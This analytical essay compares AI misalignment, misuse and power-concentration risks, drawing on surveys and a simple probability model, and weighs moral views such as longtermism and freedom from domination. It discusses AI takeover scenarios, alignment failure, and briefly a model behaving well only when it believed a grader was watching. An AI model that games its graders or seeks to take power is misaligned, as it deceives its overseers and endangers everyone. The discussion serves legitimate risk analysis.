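Both studies asked about catastrophes that almost everyone wants to avoid, and neither asked participants to choose which problems should come first. There was therefore little disagreement about values to find, so we shouldn't conclude that values hardly matter to AI strategy. Two people could agree that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100 and still disagree about whether preventing extinction should come before protecting people from surveillance today.

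Koçak and colleagues also found that the source of disagreement varied by topic. In arguments about jobs, forecasts made up 47.8 per cent of root disagreements and values 6.7 per cent. In arguments about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of all disagreements. For example, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is as good as comfort from a human, but did not dispute the evidence from Eugenia Kuyda, who makes AI companions, that they reduce loneliness. This debate was small, and the larger role of values in it was not statistically significant.

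The method has other weaknesses. The language models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value premises because speakers hadn't stated them. Two human coders checked the models' work for a sample of thirty speakers. The thousands of comparisons also reuse the same 193 conclusions (the other 16 were neutral). The researchers allowed for this in their statistics, but the 12,761 disagreements are still weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. Podcast guests may also give reasons other than the ones that convinced them.

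The main problem in comparing the three priorities is the division into optimists and pessimists. In their catalogue, Koçak and colleagues classify the argument that the danger is human misuse, not AI acting for itself, as optimistic about existential risk, and fear of concentrated power as pessimistic. A misuse-first strategist who expects terrible AI-designed plagues could therefore be grouped with someone who thinks AI is harmless. Similarly, one respondent to Field's survey wrote in a free-text answer that the pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". None of the survey's nine statements expressed that view, and the respondent might well have agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks.

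### One scale from calm to alarm

To see what goes wrong when a study sorts people by how worried they are, suppose four people rate their concern about each danger from 0 to 4.

| Person | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

Ana and Ben are misalignment-first, while Chloe and Dev are concentration-first. A study that measured how alarmed people are would group Ana with Chloe and Ben with Dev. It would also show that people who worry about one danger worry about the others, which is true of these four but doesn't show which danger each of them puts first.

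The public's answers show a similar pattern. For *Study Report*, a technical account for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 people in the United States in October 2025 about 16 concerns, from job losses to superintelligence. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, and it mostly separates people who worry more about everything from people who worry less. The left–right dimension in Joshi's political data explained a similar share, but it separated people with opposing sets of views.

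Political views didn't predict a person's overall concern. Together with age, income, education and other characteristics, they explained only 8 per cent of the variation in it. Conservatives were slightly less worried than progressives about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16), so politics may affect which dangers people emphasise.

Travis M.'s shorter article, *What's scaring people about AI?*, ranks the concerns, with misinformation first, scams and manipulation second, and authoritarian control third. Concentration of power was fifth, and handing more and more control to AI was seventh. Scores below the top three were very close, so the order of those two means little.

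Part of the general factor may have nothing to do with AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults and sorted them into four groups:

- Moderate Skeptics (17.5 per cent)
- Concerned Pragmatists (42.8 per cent)
- AI Ambivalent (10.6 per cent)
- Extreme Alarm (29.1 per cent)

People in the groups that were more worried about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as more serious problems where they lived. Rafe and colleagues think both kinds of worry express a person's underlying worldview. Some people may also be more anxious in general, or tend to choose the high end of any scale. On either explanation, a correlation between two worries about AI is poor evidence that one supports the other.

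A scale from calm to alarm can be too simple to describe people's views on AI. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, 40.9 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. They could share both Amodei's fears and his hopes, and a question about risk alone would miss the hopes.

### Surveys that separate the dangers

A few recent surveys do ask about the dangers separately. The one with the largest expert panel is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how much harm 24 risks would do over the next five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing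 the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included university researchers, government policymakers and risk specialists from financial companies.

The experts gave the three dangers fairly similar chances of causing a catastrophe.

| Risk in the study | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with no new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
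| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For power centralisation, for example, the plausible range without new safeguards ran from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. The threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly low, since $100 billion in financial losses was enough. The study had a separate category, at 21.5 per cent, for dangerous capabilities that could do harm through either misuse or misalignment.

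We can't tell from these estimates which worries go together, because each expert rated only the risks they knew about. An expert on weapons, for example, might never have given a figure for misalignment. But all the experts chose three top concerns from the full list of 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent, so both were about twice as popular as chance would predict, though roughly three-quarters of the experts left each one out.

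The combinations people chose would be more informative than the totals. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether people who chose power centralisation usually also chose inequality or weapons. They would need to allow for the limit of three choices per person. Someone who has chosen one risk has only two choices left for the other 23, so if they choose at random, the chance of also choosing any particular one falls to 8.7 per cent.

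How often people name a danger depends heavily on how the question is worded. In mid-2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most. Malicious use made up 10.6 per cent of answers, alignment and control 4.0, concentration of power 3.9 and existential risk 3.4. Most researchers named something else, such as misinformation, jobs or hype. By contrast, when *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) asked a panel about AI's risks to democratic societies, 55 per cent named concentration of power, more than named disinformation. This may partly be because the panel came from European AI policy, but the mention of democracy probably also led people to think of power.

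Few researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey put concentration of power first, yet a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. People can therefore hold many of the beliefs in a bundle without sharing the priority that goes with it.

The survey also found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to be most worried about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed). Still, 95 per cent of them worried most about something else. They were also more likely to name privacy (5 per cent against 2), which has no obvious connection with whether AGI is inevitable.

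*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (February 2026) compares priorities more directly. It reports answers from 59 people due to attend a meeting on existential risk ("x-risk") run by an effective altruism organisation. The survey asked whether their community should put more or fewer resources into each danger, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was +0.78 for people using AI to take over and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to take over.

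Views varied with forecasts here too. Respondents who thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. The respondents all moved in similar circles, so this link is less likely than most to come from mixing separate communities.

The question was about where additional effort should go, not which danger is worst. Someone could think misalignment is the worst danger and still answer "less" because it already receives most of the community's money. One respondent wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to handle it. In the comments on the survey, a critic objected that the organisers had selected partly for guests who shared their outlook, and had recommended memos arguing for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many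 guests had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the guests' votes later decided which memos got the most attention.

None of these surveys confirms that beliefs fall into three bundles, because none measures all three priorities in the same people along with their forecasts, values and trust in institutions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses research networks to show a divide between AI safety and AI ethics, but co-authorship doesn't establish whether researchers share beliefs.

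A better survey would measure alarm by asking each person to rate all three dangers, and priority by asking them to divide $100 million among the three. Correlations between the amounts would be misleading, because spending more on one danger leaves less for the others. Even if people divided the money at random, any two of the amounts would have a correlation of about −0.5. It would be more useful to compare people who are equally worried but divide the money differently. For example, researchers could test whether those who give most to preventing concentration trust companies less than those who give most to preventing misuse, and whether that difference holds within a single community.

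## The factual beliefs that decide which danger comes first

Until someone runs that survey, we can still apply the derivation test and ask which beliefs support one another, whoever holds them. For the three priorities, we can answer much of that question with a small model that uses four numbers. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

### Three dangers from four numbers

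Take a period such as the next 20 years, and let:

- t be the chance that superintelligence arrives
- m be the chance that alignment then fails and AI takes over
- c be the chance that, if alignment holds, a small group uses the obedient AI to seize lasting power
- u be the chance that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered plague, whether or not superintelligence arrives

The risk from misalignment is then t × m, the risk from concentration is t × (1 − m) × c, and the risk from misuse is u. Suppose three people agree that c is 30 per cent and u is 5 per cent, but disagree about t and m.

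| Person | t | m | Misalignment | Concentration | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 80% | 90% | 72% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Goran | 80% | 10% | 8% | 21.6% | 5% |
| Hana | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.35% | 5% |

Each of them considers a different danger the most likely. Farah's beliefs resemble Yudkowsky and Soares's. Hana's are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's, although those two would refuse to put numbers on such risks. Goran expects engineers to make AI obedient but doesn't trust the people it will obey. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on LessWrong, starts from a similar position, assuming that developers have more or less solved alignment, though it calls this "a tall ask".

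Misalignment and concentration are equally likely when

t × m = t × (1 − m) × c, which gives m = c / (1 + c).

With c at 30 per cent, the dividing line is 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23 per cent. Anyone who thinks alignment is more than 23 per cent likely to fail should expect misalignment to be the bigger risk. Since c can't exceed 100 per cent, the dividing line can't exceed 50 per cent. So someone who thinks alignment will probably fail should expect misalignment to be the bigger risk however little they trust politicians and executives.

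The chance of superintelligence, t, has dropped out of the equation, so if Goran raises it from 40 to 80 per cent, both risks double and concentration stays ahead. But t does affect the comparison with misuse. With these values of c and u, misuse can't come first for anyone who puts t above about 22 per cent, whatever they believe about alignment.

An early arrival can still affect the choice by changing m. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. If he is right, fast progress makes failed alignment more probable, so people who expect AGI soon have good reason to be more pessimistic about alignment. This might explain why AI safety leaders who expected AGI sooner were keener on misalignment work. But speed could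 raise c as well, because courts and legislatures also need time. 80,000 Hours suggests that progress could become so fast that elections come too rarely to have much influence.

The number m also combines several beliefs, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would win. Lawfare treats these as separate open questions. Suppose Farah still thinks alignment has a 90 per cent chance of failing, but gives a misaligned superintelligence only an even chance of winning. Her estimate of misalignment risk halves to 36 per cent. Her estimate of concentration risk stays at 2.4 per cent, because a small group can't seize power with an AI that doesn't obey it.

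### Concentration without superintelligence

The AI Now Institute could not reach its priority from these four numbers. If t is 5 per cent and m is 10 per cent, even a certainty that some group would seize power with an obedient superintelligence gives a concentration risk of only 4.5 per cent, still below misuse. The political-economy argument needs a fifth number, q, for the chance that a few companies or officials gain lasting, unchecked power through ordinary markets and states. The concentration risk is then roughly

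q + t × (1 − m) × c.

If q is 10 per cent, Hana's concentration risk rises from 1.35 to 11.35 per cent and becomes her largest. Farah's rises to 12.4 per cent, still far below Farah's largest risk of 72 per cent. Like Hana, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the catastrophes but rank inequality and concentrated power above them.

Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, gives a reason to think q is high. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Companies can race like that over products that are far from superintelligent. Karpf also thinks regulation can change what the market rewards, so on this view q is high but not fixed.

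The LessWrong post describes another route. If AI replaces workers, income moves from wages to the owners of capital, a much smaller group than workers. This happens whichever company wins, even if none has a decisive lead. The argument requires AI that can do much of people's work, which is more than AI Now expects but less than superintelligence. Someone who becomes more impressed by AI should therefore raise q as well as t.

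The value of q also depends on what counts as concentration. 80,000 Hours worries about a future in which a few people make all the important decisions, and notes that no company today earns even 1 per cent of the world's GDP. By that standard q may be tiny. But *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces its guide, says that some people also worry about hundreds or thousands of people holding unchecked power. That could happen much more easily. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore give very different values for q, although the lower standard also describes a less extreme outcome.

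Even with q, the model leaves out gradual disempowerment, which could still happen if alignment holds and nobody seizes power, as David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours. Goran thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives and both of those conditions are met. If gradual disempowerment happened in half of those cases, it would be Goran's most likely disaster, at about 25 per cent.

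### If alignment is nearly impossible, does concentration matter?

Extreme pessimists sometimes treat who controls AI as irrelevant. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it makes no difference whether good or bad people build superintelligence: "The AI’s preferences aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest."

The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If Farah raises m from 90 to 99 per cent, her original concentration risk falls from 2.4 to 0.24 per cent. An m that high also leaves little reason to race, because a government gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control.

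But the claim covers only people who hope to rule through superintelligence. A coup might need only AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and methods that fail on a superintelligence may work well enough on those weaker systems. Someone could believe that m is 99 per cent and still expect a dictatorship in 2028, though they wouldn't expect it to outlive the first superintelligence.

Concentrated power can also affect whether anyone builds superintelligence. If one executive can order the training run and nobody can stop it, the decision depends heavily on that person's judgment. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose would need governments strong enough to restrain the companies. So for a pessimist, unchecked power can matter because it could cause a catastrophe, even if it would never have time to become a lasting regime.

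The best argument against the irrelevance claim is that progress in alignment research raises concentration risk, because somebody could use an obedient superintelligence to seize power. If researchers lower Farah's m from 90 to 50 per cent, her misalignment risk falls from 72 to 40 per cent, but her concentration risk rises from 2.4 to 12 per cent. The rise cancels 30 per cent of the gain, and that share always equals c. So anyone who hopes to make superintelligence obedient has a reason to care who will command it, however badly they think the research is going.

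Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, seems to reason this way. In an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, he expected AI takeover and human extinction by default, but put the chance of a better future at roughly 25 to 30 per cent. In that future, countries coordinate, and democratic processes decide which values superintelligent AI should have, because a handful of systems will effectively control everything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also calls loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon, but it also judges strategies by whether they avoid misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in.

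Hard alignment can also reduce the danger from people in a subtler way. 80,000 Hours points out that someone planning to seize power may hold back if they fear that the AI will turn on them. This deterrent depends on what the plotter believes, and the true value of m matters only once they try. A plotter who wrongly trusts their AI could start a coup that ends with the AI seizing power.

### Racing against a feared rival

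The dangers are separate in the model, but people who fear one may act in ways that make another worse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI may soon allow repression on an unprecedented scale and even alter the balance of power among nations. This is a fear of power concentrated in a rival's hands, and an obvious response is to build AI faster.

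In February 2025 Amodei acknowledged on the podcast ChinaTalk that staying ahead of China was "in tension" with being careful, and that the more a country speeds up, the less time it has for caution. He liked chip export controls partly because they could widen America's lead by holding China back. By September 2026 he wanted companies in democracies to coordinate on limits to the pace of AI progress, followed by an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought this could allow more time for alignment without giving up the American lead.

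If t is 80 per cent, m is 20 per cent and c is 30 per cent, the misalignment risk is 16 per cent and the concentration risk is 19.2 per cent, for a total of 35.2 per cent. Now suppose a democracy races ahead, which cuts c to 10 per cent but doubles m to 40 per cent.

| | Misalignment | Concentration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful development | 16% | 19.2% | 35.2% |
| Racing | 32% | 4.8% | 36.8% |

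Here, racing cuts the risk of concentration by three-quarters but slightly raises the overall chance of a disaster. The comparison understates the danger of racing, because it leaves out the possibility that the winning country's own leaders use what they built to seize power.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why we should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. That is a good challenge to anyone who imagines a superintelligent AI when arguing for a race and an ordinary tool when asked about safety. But it doesn't refute every fear of a rival. A government with a much better version of the flaw-finding model might be able to coerce its neighbours by threatening their hospitals and power grids. An AI could be good enough for that without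 having a realistic way to escape its owner.

Concentration, once it exists, could also reduce the other dangers. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, and that fewer people could misuse dangerous biology if only one group had access to it. But competing to become that developer could make everyone more reckless. A person's view of how concentration affects safety may therefore depend on whether they are thinking about the race or about what happens after someone wins it.

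### Obedience and misuse

Misuse risk also depends on alignment, because an obedient AI is more useful to people with terrible aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this problem arises in practice, where users, designers and thieves can all try to turn a model towards their own goals. They don't think it follows from the meaning of "alignment", since an AI aligned with everyone whose interests count would leave nobody outside that group to become a victim.

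They examine two kinds of technique. In the more common kind, people or another AI rate a model's answers, and training on those ratings makes the model more helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful, honest model is also more useful to criminals, and a small amount of further training can undo the harmlessness. The other kind, representation engineering, directly changes a model's internal activity and can make the model either more honest or less honest. This requires access to the model's internals, which normally only its developer has, but publishing the model gives everyone that access.

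Which danger comes first also depends on the kind of alignment. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match people's goals now, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching as people change their minds. Dynamic alignment protects better against a takeover, because the AI won't drift away from what people want. But it also lets an operator give the AI new and worse orders as a plan develops. Partial alignment could leave both dangers in place, if an AI obeyed well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack but not well enough to rule out a takeover.

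To see how much this might matter, suppose that an obedient superintelligence adds a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse. The formula for misuse becomes

u = 5% + t × (1 − m) × 10%.

With t at 80 per cent, lowering m from 90 to 10 per cent raises the misuse risk from 5.8 to 12.2 per cent. That is a serious increase, but the misalignment risk falls from 72 to 8 per cent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise don't conclude that people should abandon alignment. They want researchers to report how irresponsible or malicious people could misuse each new technique.

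Some of their disagreement with concentration-first writers is only about words. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count it as misuse when AGI's designers use it to subjugate everyone else. If Goran did the same, the 21.6 per cent risk he puts under concentration would count as misuse, raising his misuse risk from 5 to 26.6 per cent. He would then be misuse-first instead of concentration-first, though his beliefs about what might happen would be the same. According to *New 80k problem profile*, others also count AI takeover as a form of power concentration.

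### The likeliest danger needn't come first

A person's priority also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Goran thinks concentration is 2.7 times as likely as misalignment, but he should still worry more about misalignment if he thinks AI takeover would be more than 2.7 times as bad as human takeover. Farah would have to consider concentration 30 times as bad to worry more about it. Hana thinks misuse is ten times as likely as misalignment. But an engineered plague would probably leave survivors, and an AI takeover might not, so she could reasonably rank misalignment higher even though she gives superintelligence only a 5 per cent chance of arriving.

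The severity of each danger depends on facts as well as on moral questions, such as how much worse extinction is than a plague. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that rule by an AI would be less bad than rule by a human tyrant. Developers reward AI for kindness and honesty, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness in people. Anyone willing to seize the world is probably worse than the average person, and may enjoy cruelty or want revenge. An AI that took over would also presumably be competent enough to avoid some disastrous mistakes.

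Davidson also gives reasons to doubt this argument. If an AI seizes power, its training has at least partly failed, and we know much less about the values it might have than about what people want. Future training may consist mostly of automated tasks that reward getting things done, which wouldn't teach kindness. This worry is serious because the late version of o3 kept its promises when it thought the grader wanted it to. A human ruler who felt completely secure might also have less reason to hurt people. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people on the site had already considered the question and decided that human takeover was probably better. Davidson's argument is too speculative to settle the matter, but it is reason enough not to assume that AI takeover must be worse.

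The other missing consideration is how much people can reduce each danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risks depends on what developers and societies do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Suppose Farah has $100 million to spend. Alignment research might lower m from 90 to 89 per cent. Her misalignment risk would fall by 0.8 points and her concentration risk would rise by 0.24, a net reduction of 0.56 points. Spending the same money on vaccines and checks on dangerous materials might lower u from 5 to 3 per cent, a reduction of 2 points. She should then fund the vaccines and checks, even though she considers misalignment 14 times as likely as misuse, unless she thinks AI takeover would be about three times as bad as the other disasters.

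Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect social measures to work better against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover. Governments can limit who has access to an AI and monitor how they use it, but by assumption they can't restrain a superintelligence that is already able to defeat them. Governments can still act before anyone releases it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures that reduce both risks "uniform improvements." These include slowing a race, making companies liable for harm and requiring outside assessments before release.

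Alignment audits could reduce the risks of both misalignment and concentration. 80,000 Hours points out that they make it harder for either an AI or a person to tamper with a system's goals in secret. Other remedies only shift the danger from one actor to another. More government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for an official. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of them is more likely to try and who could stop them.

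## Moral and political commitments: what follows from the factual beliefs and what does not

Two people could agree on every number in that model and still put different dangers first, because they have different moral values or trust different institutions. Longtermism can be the moral commitment behind misalignment-first, and critics often assume it is, but people can put misalignment first without being longtermists.

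### What longtermism adds

The longtermist argument for preventing extinction runs roughly as follows:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
2. If humanity survives, there could be vastly more of them than there are of us.
3. Extinction would stop them from ever living, which is a loss on top of the deaths it causes.
4. We can make extinction less likely.
5. Preventing it is therefore among the most important things we can do, even if it is improbable.

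Many philosophers dispute the third step. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist aren't deprived of anything.

Someone who holds that view can still put extinction first. A 5 per cent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to

0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million expected deaths,

which is more than six times the number of people who die from all causes in a year. ("Expected" means an average over many such gambles. In this one, either everyone dies or nobody does.)

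Whether that makes extinction the best thing to work on depends on what the work achieves. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for several thousand dollars. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To do as well, $1 billion of alignment research would have to lower the chance of extinction by

200,000 / 8 billion = 0.0025 percentage points,

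or one chance in 40,000. That seems a low bar, but nobody has measured what the research achieves, and some of it might speed up dangerous systems. This is a factual dispute, and people can have it without mentioning future generations.

The figure of 400 million expected deaths may be too high, because Carlsmith's 5 per cent includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. It also depends on the date. If the catastrophe came in 2090, most people alive today would already have died of something else. But hardly anyone cares only about people alive today, and people don't have to be longtermists to care about those who will be alive in 2090.

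### When longtermism changes the order

Counting future generations makes the most difference when humanity could recover from one disaster but not from another. Hana, in the earlier example, gave AI takeover a 0.5 per cent chance and catastrophic misuse 5 per cent. Suppose the takeover would kill everyone, the misuse would be a plague that kills 1 billion people, and 800 billion more people will be born if humanity survives.

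| Disaster | Chance | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss, counting future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0.5% | 40 million | 4.04 billion |
| Engineered plague | 5% | 50 million | 50 million |

The plague is slightly worse if Hana counts only the living, but the takeover is about 80 times worse if she also counts future people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued similarly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone, and held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war.

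The table assumes that humanity always recovers from the plague. If one such plague in ten led to extinction, Hana's longtermism would give her reason to put misuse first again. A longtermist's priority therefore depends heavily on how well survivors could rebuild, and judging that requires knowledge of farming and electricity as much as of AI.

Longtermism also gives great weight to a permanent dictatorship. Someone who counts only people now alive would consider a regime that lasts for those people's lifetimes about as bad as one that lasts forever. To a longtermist, the permanent regime is vastly worse because it harms every later generation.

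That still doesn't settle whether dictatorship or extinction should come first, since both are worse once future generations count. Goran, who thinks concentration is 2.7 times as likely as misalignment, should put concentration first if a permanent dictatorship would take away more than about 37 per cent (1 / 2.7) of what makes life worth living. A regime so cruel that life under it was worse than no life at all would be worse than extinction. The comparison also depends on whether AI could make a regime permanent. Dictators have always died or lost their soldiers' loyalty, and an obedient AI might prevent disloyalty more easily than death.

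### AlgorithmWatch's objections

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how institutions use automated systems, accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world. They reject what they see as the usual longtermist method, in which far-future effects dominate every decision and a slightly lower chance of extinction outweighs building a hospital. This doctrine is stronger than the view that the far future is one key priority among others.

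Müller and Spielkamp accuse people who talk about superintelligence of technological determinism. They argue that if we assume superintelligence is coming, we ask only how to align it and stop asking whether we want it and who should build it. This is a fair complaint about some executives. But they also cite Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist, and the article they cite calls for shutting AI development down. *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a sample international treaty that the institute's staff wrote to show that a global halt is possible. The staff would not have drafted it if they considered superintelligence inevitable.

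Their objection about false precision is better. We know the chance of heads from tossing many coins, whereas estimates of when AGI will arrive come from asking experts for their opinions. Multiplying such an opinion by an enormous number of future lives can make a guess look like a measurement. If Hana's table includes 800 billion future people, takeover is worse than the plague when its chance is above about 0.006 per cent, and nobody can tell whether the true chance is 0.006 per cent or a tenth of that. If she counts only people now alive, the dividing line is 0.625 per cent. It is still hard to judge whether the true chance is above that, but tiny differences in the estimate matter much less.

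A longtermist can reply that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid guessing, because a government that spends nothing on preventing extinction is acting as though the chance were negligible. The objection also has little force against people who think the chance is 5 per cent or more, because they can justify their priority by counting only people alive today.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that the arithmetic only looks neutral. Everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but adding up lives leaves no good way to include dignity or justice. On a rights-based view, a benefit to some people can't simply cancel a violation of other people's basic rights. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a paper Müller and Spielkamp criticize, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the stakes are high enough to matter on many non-utilitarian views too. Most believers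 in rights accept some limits in an emergency, such as quarantine during an epidemic. But they can reasonably ask for better evidence of the emergency than a very small probability multiplied by a very large population.

Müller and Spielkamp suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, for example, and weak democracies might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They admit that research is needed to show how common this bias is. A longtermist could accept the whole argument and conclude that protecting democracy is longtermist work. 80,000 Hours has already moved toward this view by counting concentration of power among the most pressing problems.

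They add that longtermism conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten AI companies' business. This is plausible for alignment research, which a company can fund while it keeps selling models, but much less so for a global halt, which would end the leading companies' main project.

### Domination and justice

A person can reach concentration-first without counting lives saved or lost. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as subjection to another's unchecked power. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still not free, because the master could start interfering at any time and nobody could stop him. On this view, the company that owns the flaw-finding model wrongs the hospitals even if it never breaks into anything, unless courts, inspectors or rivals can restrain it.

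Critics of AI companies often object to power itself, however its owner uses it. When Jensen Huang returned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that "no one person should wield that kind of influence". That objection would apply equally to a wiser or kinder chief executive.

People can worry about domination without having doubts about superintelligence, since the more capable AI becomes, the more power its owner has over everyone else. They even have a reason to worry if alignment succeeds. If a superintelligence ran the world kindly and nobody could overrule it, people would be in much the same position as a slave with a kind master.

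A commitment to freedom from domination doesn't always lead to concentration-first. Pettit treats this freedom as a goal for institutions to promote, so people have to ask which danger threatens it most. Farah thinks there is a 72 per cent chance that a misaligned AI takes over. Even if she cared only about domination, she should still work on misalignment, because being ruled by a machine that nobody can restrain is about as complete a form of domination as there could be.

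A different commitment is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) finds mainly utilitarian values in alignment research, where the aim is to protect as many people as possible. In AI ethics it finds egalitarian or prioritarian values. A prioritarian gives extra weight to people who are worse off, such as a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty algorithm.

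Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't by itself justify putting present harms first, because extinction would kill the worst off too. Roughly 800 million people live in extreme poverty, so a 5 per cent chance of extinction means about 40 million expected deaths among them. A stronger reason to put present harms first is that wrongdoers owe something to their victims. An insurer whose model wrongly denies a claim has to pay it, however much the insurer gives to alignment research. This duty doesn't depend on whether or when superintelligence arrives.

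But a duty of this kind binds the insurer and the courts much more clearly than it binds a charitable foundation, which has harmed nobody and can choose what to fund. People who believe that AI companies are risking everyone's death without asking them also have a claim of justice against the companies. So someone who wants society as a whole to put present harms first usually needs some doubt about superintelligence. Bristow and colleagues suggest that disagreement about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is arguably one of the root differences between the two groups, although they think the groups' values also differ independently of it. Similarly, when Koçak and colleagues' podcast guests disagreed about extinction, they disagreed far more often about causes and forecasts than about values.

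### Whom each view distrusts most

Any remedy for these dangers gives power to somebody, and these writers differ over whom to distrust most. Yudkowsky and Soares most distrust AI systems; Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most distrust terrorists and rival states; and AI Now most distrusts the companies. Howard distrusts anyone who would have exclusive access to the best models, including the regulators who decide who gets it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also distrust elected leaders and a laboratory's own senior staff. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about any one of these parties than about making everyone depend on it.

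Factual beliefs about AI only partly explain people's political commitments. Farah's view that alignment will probably fail is a good reason to distrust a superintelligence, but she can't infer from it whether Congress, Google or the United Nations would run a halt most honestly. To judge that, she needs evidence about institutions, such as how often regulators end up serving the industries they regulate. Two people who agree completely about the technology can still disagree about which institutions to trust because they have had very different experiences of governments.

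### Do people fear what threatens their way of life?

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that such attitudes shape which dangers people notice, and that people choose what to fear partly to defend the kind of society they prefer. Dan Kahan, a law professor, later developed survey questions to test a version of this theory. The questions place people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Under this theory, someone who wants a more equal society should be quick to see danger in industries that make a few people rich.

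The theory seems to fit the AI debate well. It predicts that egalitarians will fear powerful companies, as AI Now does, that individualists will fear regulators, as Howard does, and that people who value order and authority will fear criminals and hostile states. But a theory is easy to match to three examples after the fact. Misalignment is harder to fit in, because an AI takeover would destroy every kind of society. The theory could predict that individualists will dismiss the danger, because the proposed remedy is a worldwide ban, or that they will fear a machine that takes away everybody's freedom.

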